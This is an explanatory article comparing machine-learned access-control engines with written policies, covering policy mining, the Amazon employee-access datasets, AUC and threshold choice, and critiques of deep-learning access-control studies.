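# Machine-learned access-control decisions compared with explicit policies

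## What an access decision is and who or what can make it

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to the files, records, programs and devices in a computer system. Its basic unit is the access request, a question of the form "may this subject perform this action on this resource now?" The subject is usually a person but can be a program, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) also counts devices and autonomous services as subjects. Authentication is a separate, earlier step that establishes only who the subject is.

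Administrators have traditionally decided who gets access by writing rules in advance. The survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) found no work applying machine learning to the field from before 2006. Since then, researchers have used machine learning both to help write the rules and to make decisions without them. The two uses have very different consequences for anyone who must later audit or correct a decision.

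### The request, the engine and the enforcement point

Two components handle an access request. A decision engine decides whether to grant it, and an enforcement point, usually part of the application the subject is using, carries out the decision by opening the file or refusing to. Technical standards call the engine a "policy decision point", though that name fits less well when the engine contains a trained model.

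*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) is a standard for the messages between the enforcement point and the engine. A request must include a subject, an action and a resource, and can also include a context, such as the time of day or the location. The subject and resource can have attributes, which are recorded facts such as a person's department or a file's type. The engine returns true to allow the request or false to deny it. The enforcement point must follow a false, but it may still refuse access after a true if it cannot interpret extra information that came with the answer. If one request in a batch produces an error, the answer to that request defaults to false.

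The standard does not specify how the engine works internally or the language of any policy it uses. An enforcement point can therefore work the same way whether the engine evaluates a two-line policy or runs a neural network.

### Four kinds of explicit policy

An explicit policy is a written set of rules, roles or relations from which a fixed procedure derives every grant or denial of access.

An access control list belongs to a single resource and names each subject that may use it, along with the actions that subject may take. Lists are easy to understand but tedious to maintain, because somebody has to remember to remove names. Hu and colleagues point out that users accumulate privileges when nobody does.

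In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles such as manager or analyst and then assigns people to those roles. When someone changes jobs, only their role has to change. This works less well when a decision depends on several facts at once. Access to medical records, for instance, might depend on where the person is and whether they have had recent privacy training. Each combination of facts needs its own role, and the resulting proliferation of roles is known as "role explosion".

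Attribute-based access control removes the intermediate layer and bases rules directly on attributes. In an example from Hu and colleagues, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse needs the right attributes on file, but the rule does not have to change. Access lists and roles are in some ways special cases of this scheme in which identity or role is the only attribute.

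Relationship-based access control bases decisions on a connection between subject and resource, as when a social network shows a photo to friends of the owner's friends. The best-known engine of this type is Google's Zanzibar, which serves Drive, Photos and YouTube, among other products (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019). OpenFGA, a project that follows the same design, gives the basic check as "Is user U related to object O via relation R?" in its explainer *What is Google Zanzibar?* The configuration can state that every editor of a document is also a viewer, so one stored fact, that someone is an editor, is enough to establish that they can both edit and view it.

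### Dana and the payroll records

A small attribute-based policy will serve as the running example. A firm protects its payroll records with two rules:

- Rule 1: anyone in finance may read payroll records.
- Rule 2: anyone in finance at level 3 or above may write to payroll records.

The engine denies whatever no rule allows. Dana is a contractor in finance at level 3.

Dana asks to read a payroll record. The engine finds that Dana works in finance and grants the request under Rule 1. It also grants Dana's request to change the record, because Dana meets Rule 2's conditions on department and level. It denies a request to delete the record because neither rule covers deletion. If Dana moves to marketing, the engine will deny the next read request too, even though the policy hasn't changed. Dana is a contractor, and the firm may not have meant to let contractors change payroll records, but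 the engine doesn't check employment status because neither rule mentions it.

A learned decision model reaches its answers differently. Its developers collect past requests, each with the attributes of subject and resource and the decision somebody made at the time. They then train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here grant and deny. One of the simplest classifiers, logistic regression, gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weights that apply, and converts the sum *s* into a probability:

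p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model trained on requests to write to payroll records has a starting value of −4, and adds 3 for finance, adds 2 for level 3 or above and subtracts 2 for being a contractor. Dana's sum is −4 + 3 + 2 − 2 = −1, which gives a probability of about 0.27. A permanent colleague in the same department at the same level scores +1, or about 0.73. The engine grants a request when the probability exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the colleague may write to the records and Dana may not, while at 0.25 both may. Neural networks replace the sum with a far more complicated function, but *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same comparison, with a threshold of 0.5.

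The penalty for contractors comes from the record. Managers in this imaginary firm mostly turned contractors down, and the model learned the pattern in training without anyone writing it as a rule. That could be a gain if the managers were following a sensible practice that the written policy had missed. But the pattern could also be an accident. Those contractors may not yet have passed a background check, which Dana has passed but the attributes don't include. The weight is −2 in either case, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

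### Written, mined and learned

The term "machine learning in access control" is used for arrangements that differ in what decides the request. In the familiar case, people write the policy, as when the head of finance and an administrator agree on Rules 1 and 2 and enter them. A mined policy is also a set of explicit rules, but an algorithm extracts them from logs or existing permissions. With a learned decision model, the engine has no rules to apply, and the model's output grants or denies the request.

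Mining is the easiest of these for outsiders to misclassify. Xu and Stoller (2013), in *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies*, presented what they believed to be the first algorithm for extracting attribute rules. Its input is a table of who currently holds which permission, together with the attributes of users and resources. The algorithm starts from one entry, which in the payroll firm might be Omar in finance, who may read a payroll file that belongs to finance. It turns that entry into a candidate rule, roughly "people in finance may read payroll files belonging to finance". It then tries to make the rule cover more entries by replacing fixed values with constraints, so the candidate might become "people may read payroll files belonging to their own department". Finally, the algorithm merges and simplifies the candidates and keeps the best.

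The learning ends at that point. The rules then go into an ordinary policy engine, but an administrator can read them first and remove some. This review is useful because the stretched rule and the original give the same decisions for every file the firm has today, but will give different ones once another department opens its own payroll file.

The records also have flaws. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, observe that permissions in many organisations have built up piecemeal over years, so the logs include the effects of undocumented manual changes and old settings. A miner that faithfully reproduces the log will reproduce these effects too. In their system, LANTERN, a conventional mining algorithm finds the rules. A language model, which does not itself grant access, writes the code that reads the log files.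 It also puts the mined rules into plain English so that managers can compare them with what they intended.

Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Machine Learning in Access Control*, a later review with the same main title as the 2022 survey. They classify mining as "ML assisted" access control and reserve "ML based" for systems in which the model itself serves as the policy. Usage is less strict elsewhere. EPDE-ML, for example, uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs the system combines, to permit or deny each request. The 2025 review classifies it under access decisions, but the 2022 deep-learning paper, which has two authors in common with the review, lists it among "policy mining algorithms".

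A single decision tree is harder to classify, because each path from its root to an outcome reads as a rule. The classification depends on what the engine uses to decide requests. If an administrator has written the tree out as rules, reviewed them and loaded them into the engine, the firm has a mined policy. If the engine instead runs whatever tree the latest training produced, the firm has replaced its rules with a learned decision model, though one that is unusually easy to read.

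### False grants and false denials

Any engine can err in two directions. A false grant is a request allowed that should have been denied, and a false denial is a request denied that should have been allowed. The corresponding rates have different denominators:

- false grant rate = false grants ÷ all requests that should have been denied
- false denial rate = false denials ÷ all requests that should have been allowed

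Lowering the threshold for granting access can only add grants, so false denials fall or stay the same, while false grants rise or stay the same.

In the literature, "false positive" can mean either of these errors, because "positive" refers to whatever the classifier is meant to detect. Classifiers in studies of employee access detect requests to grant, so a false positive is a request granted wrongly. In work on AI agents, the term means a safe action mistaken for a dangerous one and blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the classifier that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions, is an example of this second usage.

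| | Employee access (Nobi and colleagues) | AI agents (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | a grant | a dangerous action |
| "False positive" | false grant | false denial |
| "False negative" | false denial | false grant |

A low false positive rate is thus good news about security in one column and good news about convenience in the other.

Wrongly granting access and wrongly refusing it rarely do equal harm. Nobi and colleagues note in the 2025 review that unauthorised access can do more damage than a refusal. Wrong grants are also harder to notice, because employees will complain when they cannot open a file but have little reason to complain when they can open too many. A wrong refusal can still be the more harmful error, as when a doctor is locked out of a patient's record in an emergency.

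Both definitions use the words "should have been", so someone has to supply a standard for the correct decision. Measured against Rule 2, the classifier's refusal to let Dana write is a false denial. If the firm never wanted contractors to change payroll records, the refusal is correct and the grant under Rule 2 was the error. Experiments usually treat recorded decisions, or the rules that generated an artificial dataset, as the truth. An accuracy figure from such an experiment measures agreement with those decisions or rules, which may contain mistakes.

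### Why organisations looked for automation

Explicit policies take skilled labour, much of it before anyone writes a rule. Organisations hold plenty of data about their users, but little of it is in a form that a rule can use. In an example from Nobi and colleagues, someone has to reduce a customer's joining date, spending history and credit history to an attribute such as "platinum" status before an administrator can write rules that mention it. Karimi, Aldairi and colleagues (2020), in *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs*, call developing a single policy by hand "tedious, costly, and error-prone" for a large organisation with several computing environments, each perhaps with its own access-control model.

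Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real life challenges in access-control management*, interviewed thirteen administrators who managed access to file systems or physical spaces. They found that several people make a policy and several different people implement it, so the person typing in Rule 2 may never have heard the discussion about contractors.

Some permissions usually end up too broad and others too narrow. Administrators over-provision to save themselves work, which leads to false grants, and under-provision to tighten security, which leads to false denials. A large organisation can easily have both problems at once.

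Explicit policy engines can answer quickly at almost any scale. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar handles trillions of access lists and millions of requests a second, and answers 95% of requests in under 10 milliseconds. The harder task is keeping the engines' policies in line with what people need. Asking a person every time doesn't help much, if users of Anthropic's coding agent are typical. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts.

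Policy mining is meant to reduce the work of writing rules. A learned decision model could do more, since it can use the raw data as it is and decide on combinations of attributes that no administrator foresaw. But it is trained on the past decisions of the same overworked administrators. Unless someone cleans those records first, the training data will include overly broad permissions as examples of correct grants.

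## Predicting access approvals from Amazon's employee records

Much of the research on learned access decisions uses records that Amazon released. One set, from 2013, contains individual access requests and people's decisions on them. An older set, from 2011, lists which employees held which permissions.

### The 2013 competition

Amazon published the newer dataset on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. OpenML's *Amazon_employee_access* (2015), a public copy of the data, preserves the task description. New employees often learn what access they lack when they are denied entry to a system, and a knowledgeable supervisor then takes time to grant it manually. The same thing happens when people change roles. Amazon wanted a model that would make these access decisions automatically as employees entered and left roles, with as little human involvement as possible.

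The records date from 2010 and 2011. *Your Job Role Determines Your Access Privileges*, a Dartmouth College course project by Jiang, Sha and Tian, reports 32,769 rows for training and 58,921 for testing. Each row represents one request and gives a number for the resource and eight attributes of the employee. The training rows also have a label, 1 for a grant and 0 for a denial. Contestants had to predict this label for the test rows.

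| Column | Example of what a code stands for | Distinct codes in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | (not disclosed) | 7,518 |
| Manager | the manager's employee number | 4,243 |
| Role grouping 1 | US Engineering | 128 |
| Role grouping 2 | US Retail | 177 |
| Department | Retail | 449 |
| Title | Senior Engineering Retail Manager | 343 |
| Role family, extended | Retail Manager, Software Engineering | 2,358 |
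| Role family | Retail Manager | 67 |
| Role code | Manager | 343 |

All the codes are arbitrary integers. The first training row shows that someone in department 123472, whose manager is employee 85475, got access to resource 39353. Outsiders can't tell what that resource is. The size of a number has no meaning either, so a model has to treat each code as a label. FastML, a machine-learning blog that covered the contest while it was running, noticed that the role code only repeats the title under different numbers, which leaves seven useful attributes.

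The rows contain no identifier for the employee, so two colleagues with the same manager and job description look the same. They identify each resource only by a number, so a model has no information about a resource that never appears in the training data.

### Accuracy and AUC

The training labels consist of 30,872 grants and 1,897 denials, so 94.2% are grants. (Nobi and colleagues put the share at about 93% in their deep-learning paper.) An engine that granted every request would agree with 94.2% of the labels, with a false denial rate of zero and a false grant rate of 100%.

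Statisticians call such data imbalanced, and accuracy is a poor measure for them. Kaggle contestants competed on AUC instead, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen approved request above a randomly chosen denied one. A small invented list shows how to work it out:

| Request | Model's score | Recorded decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | granted |
| B | 0.95 | granted |
| C | 0.90 | denied |
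| D | 0.85 | granted |
| E | 0.60 | granted |
| F | 0.30 | denied |

Four granted requests and two denied ones make eight pairs of one granted and one denied request. All four granted requests outrank F, but only A and B outrank C. The model ranks six of the eight pairs correctly, so its AUC is 6/8, or 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one about 0.5. Tied pairs count as half, so an engine that gives every request the same score also gets 0.5.

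Results listed on OpenML for some simple classifiers show that a lower error rate can come with a much worse AUC. Several heavily pruned decision trees have an error rate of only 6%, but their AUC is 0.5, so they separate denials from grants no better than chance. Naive Bayes, a basic method that treats the attributes as independent of one another, is wrong on 11% of rows, which is more than if it granted every request. But its AUC is 0.77, so it separates the requests people refused from those they granted much better than chance.

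### How the winning entry worked

Duan and Solecki published the winning program in *Amazon Employee Access Challenge*. It used models that were standard for the time, and much of it converts the codes in the employee records into a form those models could use.

Their logistic regressions use one-hot encoding, which gives each code its own column, with a 1 if the row has that code and a 0 if it doesn't. This would turn the nine original columns into 15,626. A logistic regression can then learn a separate weight for each manager, department and resource, like the weights for finance and for contractors in the payroll example.

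But adding up separate weights seriously limits the policies a model can represent. Suppose that engineers should get the code repository but not the accounts ledger, and accountants the ledger but not the repository. The model has four weights, one for each job and one for each resource. The two combinations it must grant use the same four weights as the two it must deny, so each pair of combinations has the same total score. The model therefore can't score both of the combinations it must grant higher than both of those it must deny.

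Duan and Solecki therefore combined the existing codes into new ones. For example, "engineer asking for the repository" becomes a category with its own weight. They adapted code from another contestant, Miroslaw Horbal, that leaves out the redundant role code and forms every pair and triple of the other eight columns. That gives 28 pairs and 56 triples, or 92 columns with the originals. Many of the combinations are rare. Solecki's program groups those that occur only once into one category and those that occur twice into another.

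The program then selects from the 92 columns. It starts with none, tries adding each column in turn, measures AUC on rows held out from training, and keeps the column that raises AUC the most. It repeats this until no addition improves AUC. Duan's saved lists have between 18 and 28 columns, and all include the resource on its own and the triple of resource, manager and first role grouping.

The tree-based models also received counts, including how often each code occurs, what share of a department's requests are for the resource in question, and how many different resources appear under the same manager. A high share probably means that the department needs the resource. The program computes these counts over the training and test rows together, which was possible because the contest provided the test requests in advance, without their labels. An engine answering live requests can't include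 future requests in its counts.

Duan averaged the predictions of fourteen models: five logistic regressions, five random forests and four gradient-boosting models. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Solecki combined a logistic regression with a weighted mix of three tree-based methods. For the final entry, they put both sets of predictions on a common scale and took a weighted average, two-thirds Duan's and one-third Solecki's. The result ranks requests but no longer gives the probability that a supervisor would approve them. A ranking was enough because the contest was judged on AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions.

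Scores rose during the contest. When FastML wrote about it, an AUC of 0.875 would have put an entrant comfortably in the top fifth. CLIST, a site that collects contest results, lists a final score of 0.90 for 167th place, so the winning score was at least about that high.

### Scores in recent benchmarks

The Amazon data have since become a standard test for methods that make predictions from tables. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) included them in *TabArena*, among 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053.

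Current scores come from *FTFM* (2026), which compares five methods using BeyondArena, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond IID* (2026). Three of the five are tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained in advance on a large number of tables, which can take in the labelled rows of a new table and make predictions without further training. *FTFM* reports errors, and subtracting them from 1 gives the following AUCs:

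| Method | Type | AUC on the Amazon data |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | gradient boosting | 0.887 |
| RealMLP | neural network | 0.872 |
| FTFM | tabular foundation model | 0.868 |
| TabICLv2 | tabular foundation model | 0.858 |
| TabPFN-3 | tabular foundation model | 0.851 |

The conversion assumes that the error is 1 minus AUC. *Localized TabICLv2* (2026) supports this assumption, since it reports an AUC of 0.859 for TabICLv2 on the same data.

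Foundation models, the newest kind, come last, which is a little surprising because they do very well on many other tables. But this table consists entirely of codes, some with thousands of values. In *TabPrep*, Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026) tested which patterns each type of method can learn from such data. Only CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program designed for data with many categories, learned effects that depend on a combination of categories, like the combinations Duan and Solecki had built by hand. Gradient boosting in general doesn't have this advantage, since XGBoost, another widely used program of this type, scores 0.830 in *Localized TabICLv2*.

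Methods have not necessarily got worse since 2013, because the contest and the recent benchmarks tested them under different conditions. Contestants trained on all 32,769 labelled rows, and Kaggle scored them on separate test rows. *TabArena* splits the labelled rows into three parts, trains on two and tests on the third, so each model learns from about 21,800 rows. The benchmarks also run each method without features designed for this dataset. The recent scores are best treated as a comparison of methods under equal conditions, and the 2013 scores as history.

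Both benchmarks aim to choose splits that suit the application, but this is hard to do for the Amazon data. *Beyond IID* gives the example of a bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens. The bank should test its model on transactions later than those in the training data, because a random split would make some models look better than they are. An access engine needs the same kind of test. But the Amazon rows have no dates, so nobody can use them to test how well a model trained on one year's decisions would handle the next year's requests.

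### Choosing a threshold

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but an engine compares each score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the engine grants every request in the list of six except F, and C is the only false grant. Replacing each score with its square root preserves the order, so AUC is still 0.75, but F's score rises from 0.30 to 0.55. At the same threshold, the engine now grants all six requests, and the false grant rate rises from 50% to 100%.

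Setting the threshold more carefully can't always solve the problem, because two models with the same AUC can be good at different things. Imagine two models that both score 0.9 on the Amazon training rows:

- Model P places 10% of the denied requests above every approved one, and the other denied requests below them all. With the right threshold it makes no false denials, but it lets through 190 requests that people refused. The only way to stop those 190 is to deny every request.
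- Model Q places 10% of the approved requests below every denied one, and the other approved requests above them all. It can avoid false grants completely, at the cost of 3,087 false denials.

A firm guarding payroll records would want Q, while one that mainly wants fewer help-desk calls might prefer P. An AUC of 0.9 does not help either firm choose between them.

The imbalance in the labels makes a threshold of 0.5 especially permissive. Grants outnumber denials by about 16 to 1, so a model whose probabilities match the data will put a request below 0.5 only if its attributes are more than about 16 times as common among denials as among grants. This probably explains much of the high false grant rate that Nobi and colleagues found when they ran neural networks on these data at that threshold.

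### What an approval label records

A label of 1 means that someone approved an employee's request for access to a resource. The data don't include the reason for the decision or whether the employee ever used the access. A refusal could mean that the resource was sensitive or that the employee had picked the wrong item from a menu. A supervisor may have approved a request after checking it carefully or just to clear a queue, and the model receives the same label either way.

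The requests aren't a random sample of all possible requests. People mostly ask for access they think they need and have some chance of getting, which may be why so many requests were approved. Nobi and colleagues count 9,560 users in the training data, presumably distinct combinations of attributes, since the rows don't identify people. With 7,518 resources, that makes about 72 million possible user-resource pairs, and the data cover fewer than one in 2,000 of them.

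Some of the employee-resource pairs missing from the records are ones a security team would worry about. For example, the records will not contain a denial for a warehouse worker who has never had a reason to request the payroll database. If an intruder takes over that worker's account and makes the request, the model has to extrapolate from requests that honest employees made. A written policy that denies anything its rules don't allow would refuse the request.

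Even the requests that people did make include few denials. There are 1,897 denials and 7,518 resources, so at least 5,621 resources, about three-quarters of the total, have none. For these resources, a model can learn about denials only from decisions about other resources.

Amazon's description of the contest also mentions revoking access, but these labels record only whether someone approved a request at the time, not whether the employee should still have that access a year later.

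### The 2011 data and the limit on accuracy

The older dataset is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Amazon Access Samples* (2011), which Ken Montanez contributed. Its main file has one row per employee, with the person's manager, department, location, job code and seven other attributes. Thousands of further columns stand for resources and groups, and a 1 means that the person has that access. A second file lists when people gained or lost access, with the dates of the request and the authorisation.

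Nobi and colleagues report that the dataset covers over 36,000 users and 27,000 permissions. Fewer than 10% of users had requested any given permission, so most studies keep only the five to eight most popular ones. Nobi and colleagues used seven permissions and 4,224 users in their own experiment. About three-quarters of their labels were denials, whereas most labels in the Kaggle data are approvals. A 0 is also weaker evidence of a denial here than in the Kaggle competition, because in the main file it means only that the person doesn't have the access. Many of those people may never have asked for it.

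Nobi and colleagues also found users with identical attributes and different permissions, which limits how accurate any engine can be. Suppose 100 people with the same attributes request the same resource, and supervisors grant 90 of the requests and deny 10. A fixed function of those attributes has to give all 100 the same answer, which differs from the supervisors' decisions in 10 cases if it grants the requests and in 90 if it denies them. This is true of a written rule, a mined policy or a neural network with a billion weights. Answering at random would not help, because granting each request with probability *q* would produce 90 − 80*q* differences on average, which is lowest, at 10, when *q* is 1.

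For a whole dataset, the calculation sorts the requests into groups with identical attributes and adds up the smaller count in each group:

minimum disagreements = sum over all groups of min(grants, denials)

If the data also contain a group of ten identical requests with four grants and six denials, the minimum is 10 + 4 = 14 errors out of 110 requests. An engine that uses only these attributes can therefore match at most 87.3% of the labels.

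Like any accuracy figure, the limit concerns agreement with the labels. If the ten refusals were mistakes, an engine that granted all 100 requests would be right every time and still score 90%. If the refusals were correct, the supervisors must have known something that the attributes leave out. In the payroll firm, it might have been the background check that Dana has passed and some other contractors haven't. Recording the check as an attribute would split the group and raise the limit for both written rules and learned models. Adding employee numbers would also split the group, and a model could then match every label in the training data, but only by memorising individuals, which wouldn't help when a new employee makes the same request.

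## Neural networks that replace the written policy

An engine that replaces a written policy must grant or deny each request, usually for several operations on the same resource, whereas the contestants who worked with Amazon's records only ranked requests. In 2022, Nobi and colleagues proposed Deep Learning Based Access Control, in which a neural network makes all of these decisions. They think such networks could eventually replace written policies, though they don't advocate an immediate switch.

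### Earlier learned engines

Learned engines are rare even in research. The 2025 review by Nobi and colleagues lists only nine papers from 2006 to 2024 in which a trained model makes the access decision itself. The earliest, by Chang and colleagues (2006), used a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap. The classifier sorted users into groups with different access based on the password and login time an administrator had given each user, so it was partly an authentication system.

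Cappelletti and colleagues (2019) compared a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network. They trained all four on both Amazon datasets and on a log from an incident-management process. Accuracy was high on the incident log, whose entries formed well-separated clusters. It was only about 50% on the Amazon data because, according to the review, the records were sparse. The neural network handled the sparse records best.

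Granting every request in the Kaggle set would match 94.2% of the labels, so the 50% figure probably comes from a measure, or a selection of rows, that gives grants and denials equal weight. Guessing would also score 50% under that weighting. Models in recent benchmarks have reached an AUC of 0.887 on the Kaggle records, so the data contain more information than these classifiers used.

In 2021, Liu and colleagues published EPDE-ML, the random-forest engine. One phase answers requests with the trained forest, and a separate phase updates the forest when the policy changes. A decision took about 0.115 seconds regardless of the policy's size. The review reports an accuracy of 92.6% and an AUC of 0.975 on Amazon's Kaggle data. An engine that granted every request would have a higher accuracy, but the AUC is far higher than any recent benchmark score. The review also cites this paper as an example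 of preprocessing to compensate for poor datasets, so its test rows may well have had a different mix of grants and denials from the original data.

Another 2021 engine, by Karimi and colleagues, addressed the shortage of labelled requests with reinforcement learning. The engine decides a request, an administrator tells it whether the decision was right, and it adjusts. To speed up learning, the researchers tried four ways of giving the engine a head start based on how attribute values are related. Because the engine learns from its own decisions, an early wrong grant gives someone real access unless the administrator checks the decision before anyone acts on it.

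### How the network decides a request

Nobi and colleagues train their network on rows that each describe one user and one resource. In their example, user 1011 has eight attributes with the values 30, 49, 5, 26, 63, 129, 3 and 42, and resource 2021 has eight of its own. The row ends with the digits 1 1 0 1, meaning this user may perform the first, second and fourth operations on this resource, but not the third.

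After training, the engine handles a request in five steps:

1. It receives the names of a user, a resource and an operation, such as Alice, project A and operation 2.
2. It looks up the attributes of Alice and project A in the organisation's databases.
3. It converts each attribute value into a row of ones and zeros.
4. The network takes these rows and calculates four probabilities, one for each operation.
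5. The engine compares the probability for operation 2 with a threshold of 0.5 and grants the request if it is higher.

For the artificial datasets, the third step uses one-hot encoding, which gives every code its own column. The Amazon data have too many codes for this to be practical, so Nobi and colleagues wrote each code as a binary number instead. This reduces the columns needed for the 4,243 managers from 4,243 to 13. The drawback is that the network receives similar inputs for two managers whose numbers share most of their binary digits, even though the numbers are arbitrary.

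Nobi and colleagues tried three network designs developed for image recognition. ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in its block. Xception filters each channel of its input separately and then mixes the results. Image networks aren't an obvious choice for access requests, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related but the order of attributes in a request is arbitrary. The researchers consider their approach independent of the network design and used these three as examples.

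Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. If the network gives an operation the probability *p*, the penalty is:

- −log(*p*) if the recorded decision was a grant
- −log(1 − *p*) if the recorded decision was a denial

When the predicted probability of a grant is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 if the recorded decision is a grant and 2.30 if it is a denial. When the probability is 0.1, these penalties are swapped. A confident false grant therefore gets the same penalty as an equally confident false denial.

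A neural network has no written rules to edit or read, so an administrator can change a permission only by changing the network's weights and needs separate techniques to explain a decision.

### Artificial organisations with hidden attributes

Nobi and colleagues tested the networks on the two Amazon datasets and on eight artificial ones, each representing an organisation. They created the artificial data with a method adapted from Xu and Stoller, in which a program generates attributes and random rules that use them, then creates users and resources that satisfy the rules. For example, if a rule allows students to read their own department's documents, the program might create a computer-science student and a computer-science document, and record that the student may read the document.

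The first artificial data were too easy. When the researchers plotted the rows on a two-dimensional map that places similar rows close together, rows with the same permissions formed separate groups, and one rule per group would have been enough. But on a map of Amazon's Kaggle data, grants and denials overlapped heavily. To make their own data harder, the researchers limited each attribute to between 6 and 20 values, so that more users looked alike. In six of the eight datasets, they also used some attributes to decide the permissions and then hid those attributes from every method under test.

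| Users | Resources | Attributes of each user and resource | Of these, hidden | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 4,500 | 8 | 0 | 10,964 |
| 5,250 | 5,250 | 8 | 0 | 12,690 |
| 5,250 | 5,250 | 10 | 2 | 19,535 |
| 4,500 | 4,500 | 11 | 3 | 20,979 |
| 4,500 | 7,194 | 11 | 3 | 20,033 |
| 4,500 | 4,500 | 13 | 5 | 22,583 |
| 4,500 | 6,738 | 13 | 5 | 28,751 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 10 | 2 | 32,557 |

Hiding attributes simulates an organisation whose administrators consider facts that are not recorded in the database. But the hidden attributes were minor ones, which the program never used in the constraints that link a user to a resource, such as the requirement that both belong to the same department.

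Each method was trained on 80% of the rows and tested on the other 20%. The smallest dataset has about 20 million possible user-resource pairs, and its rows cover one in 1,850 of them. A user appears in 2.4 rows on average. The test pairs were not in the training data, but many of the users in them probably were, which makes the test easier than deciding requests from newly hired staff.

### Results against random forests and mined rules

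The main measure in the study is F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the engine's grants that were proper, and recall is the share of proper requests that it granted, or 1 minus the false denial rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the artificial data, the neural networks had the highest F1 scores. They beat random forests by 0.03 to 0.09 on the larger datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but one of the eight. Support vector machines and a shallower neural network did worst. The random forests and support vector machines used a standard software library's default settings, so tuning them might narrow the gap.

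On the Amazon data, the deep networks had no clear advantage. All the methods scored well on the Kaggle set, but F1 is a poor guide there because it ignores correct denials. An engine that grants every request has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.97. The same engine would score 0.40 on the other Amazon set, where about three-quarters of the labels are denials. None of the methods did well on that set. Nobi and colleagues explain the poor results by the presence of users who have identical attributes but different permissions. They also note that the Amazon data cover only a small part of the company's access decisions, which is one reason they created artificial data.

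The researchers also compared the networks with two rule miners and with EPDE-ML. The first miner was Xu and Stoller's, and the second was Rhapsody, which Cotrini and colleagues designed for logs that contain only a small share of possible requests. The error rates differed greatly:

| Engine | False grant rate | False denial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from Xu and Stoller's miner | among the lowest | 75% to 100% |
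| Rules from Rhapsody | among the lowest | 15% to 80% |
| EPDE-ML (random forest) | 6% to 23% on artificial data | above 10% on average |
| Deep networks, balanced data | mostly below 5% | below 5% |

A firm could not use rules that deny three-quarters of proper requests, however few false grants they make. The deep networks made few false grants and few false denials on data with similar numbers of grants and denials. On the Kaggle data, however, both they and EPDE-ML had high false grant rates. That is a serious weakness, because these are the only data in the study that record people's decisions on actual requests.

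### A perfect written policy existed

Nobi and colleagues conclude that deep learning generalises better and decides more accurately than rules, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that it outperformed the rules the policy miners found. Rules generated every permission in the artificial data, so an explicit policy with no errors existed for each artificial dataset. In the two datasets without hidden attributes, every method had all the information needed to write that policy down, but the miners failed to find it.

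In the other six datasets, rules that use only the visible attributes may not be able to match every label. The networks have the same limit, and a table with one rule for each combination of attribute values could reproduce a network's decisions exactly. With 16 visible attributes and only six values for each, the table would need about 2.8 trillion rules, too many for anyone to read. But a short set of rules would probably do nearly as well on these data, because the permissions came from rules.

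The choice of miners also matters, because Xu and Stoller's original algorithm was designed for a full table of current permissions and this test gave it a small sample. A correct general rule covers many permissions that are missing from the sample, so the algorithm will tend to treat it as too broad. Xu and Stoller had already developed a variant for incomplete records in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014). Its mined policies did not match the originals perfectly but were close enough to give administrators a useful starting point, even when the log covered only a fraction of the permissions. Nobi and colleagues did not include this variant. They chose methods whose code they could obtain, understand and modify.

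Rhapsody was designed for sparse logs, so it is a fairer baseline. But Nobi and colleagues tried several settings for it and kept the policy with the highest F1 among those with a false grant rate below 5%, a cap they did not apply to the networks. The cap partly explains why Rhapsody made so few false grants, and it may have ruled out policies with fewer false denials.

Miners can do much better on other data. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, wrote a miner in the style of Xu and Stoller's and ran it on four public policies. It scored an F1 of 0.93 on policies for a document-handling service and a university, and 0.87 on one for project management, with 8 to 35 rules each. On the fourth, a workforce-management policy, it found only one rule and scored 0.006. That policy has 25 attributes, so the researchers had to limit the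 search to rules with at most two conditions, and they attribute the failure to that limit rather than to the algorithm. The scores aren't directly comparable with those in the 2022 study, since both the data and the program were different, but they show that a weak result for one miner on one kind of data is poor evidence about rules in general.

The 2022 study is still useful for an organisation that has only a sample of its past decisions and nobody who can say what the rules were. It shows that a deep network may recover the pattern better than an off-the-shelf policy miner. The Amazon results don't show whether this advantage extends to decisions that people made one at a time, for reasons of their own.

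### Engines since 2022

Later work has applied the idea to new settings and new kinds of model. Nobi (2022), in *Towards Machine Learning Based Access Control*, used the same networks to predict whether phone users would want to give an app a permission, and over 88% of the predictions were right. *ZT-DAC* (2026), a system for controlling equipment such as solar panels and batteries, gives learning a smaller role. It first checks each request against a written policy, then a trained model adds a trust score based on behaviour, context and the device.

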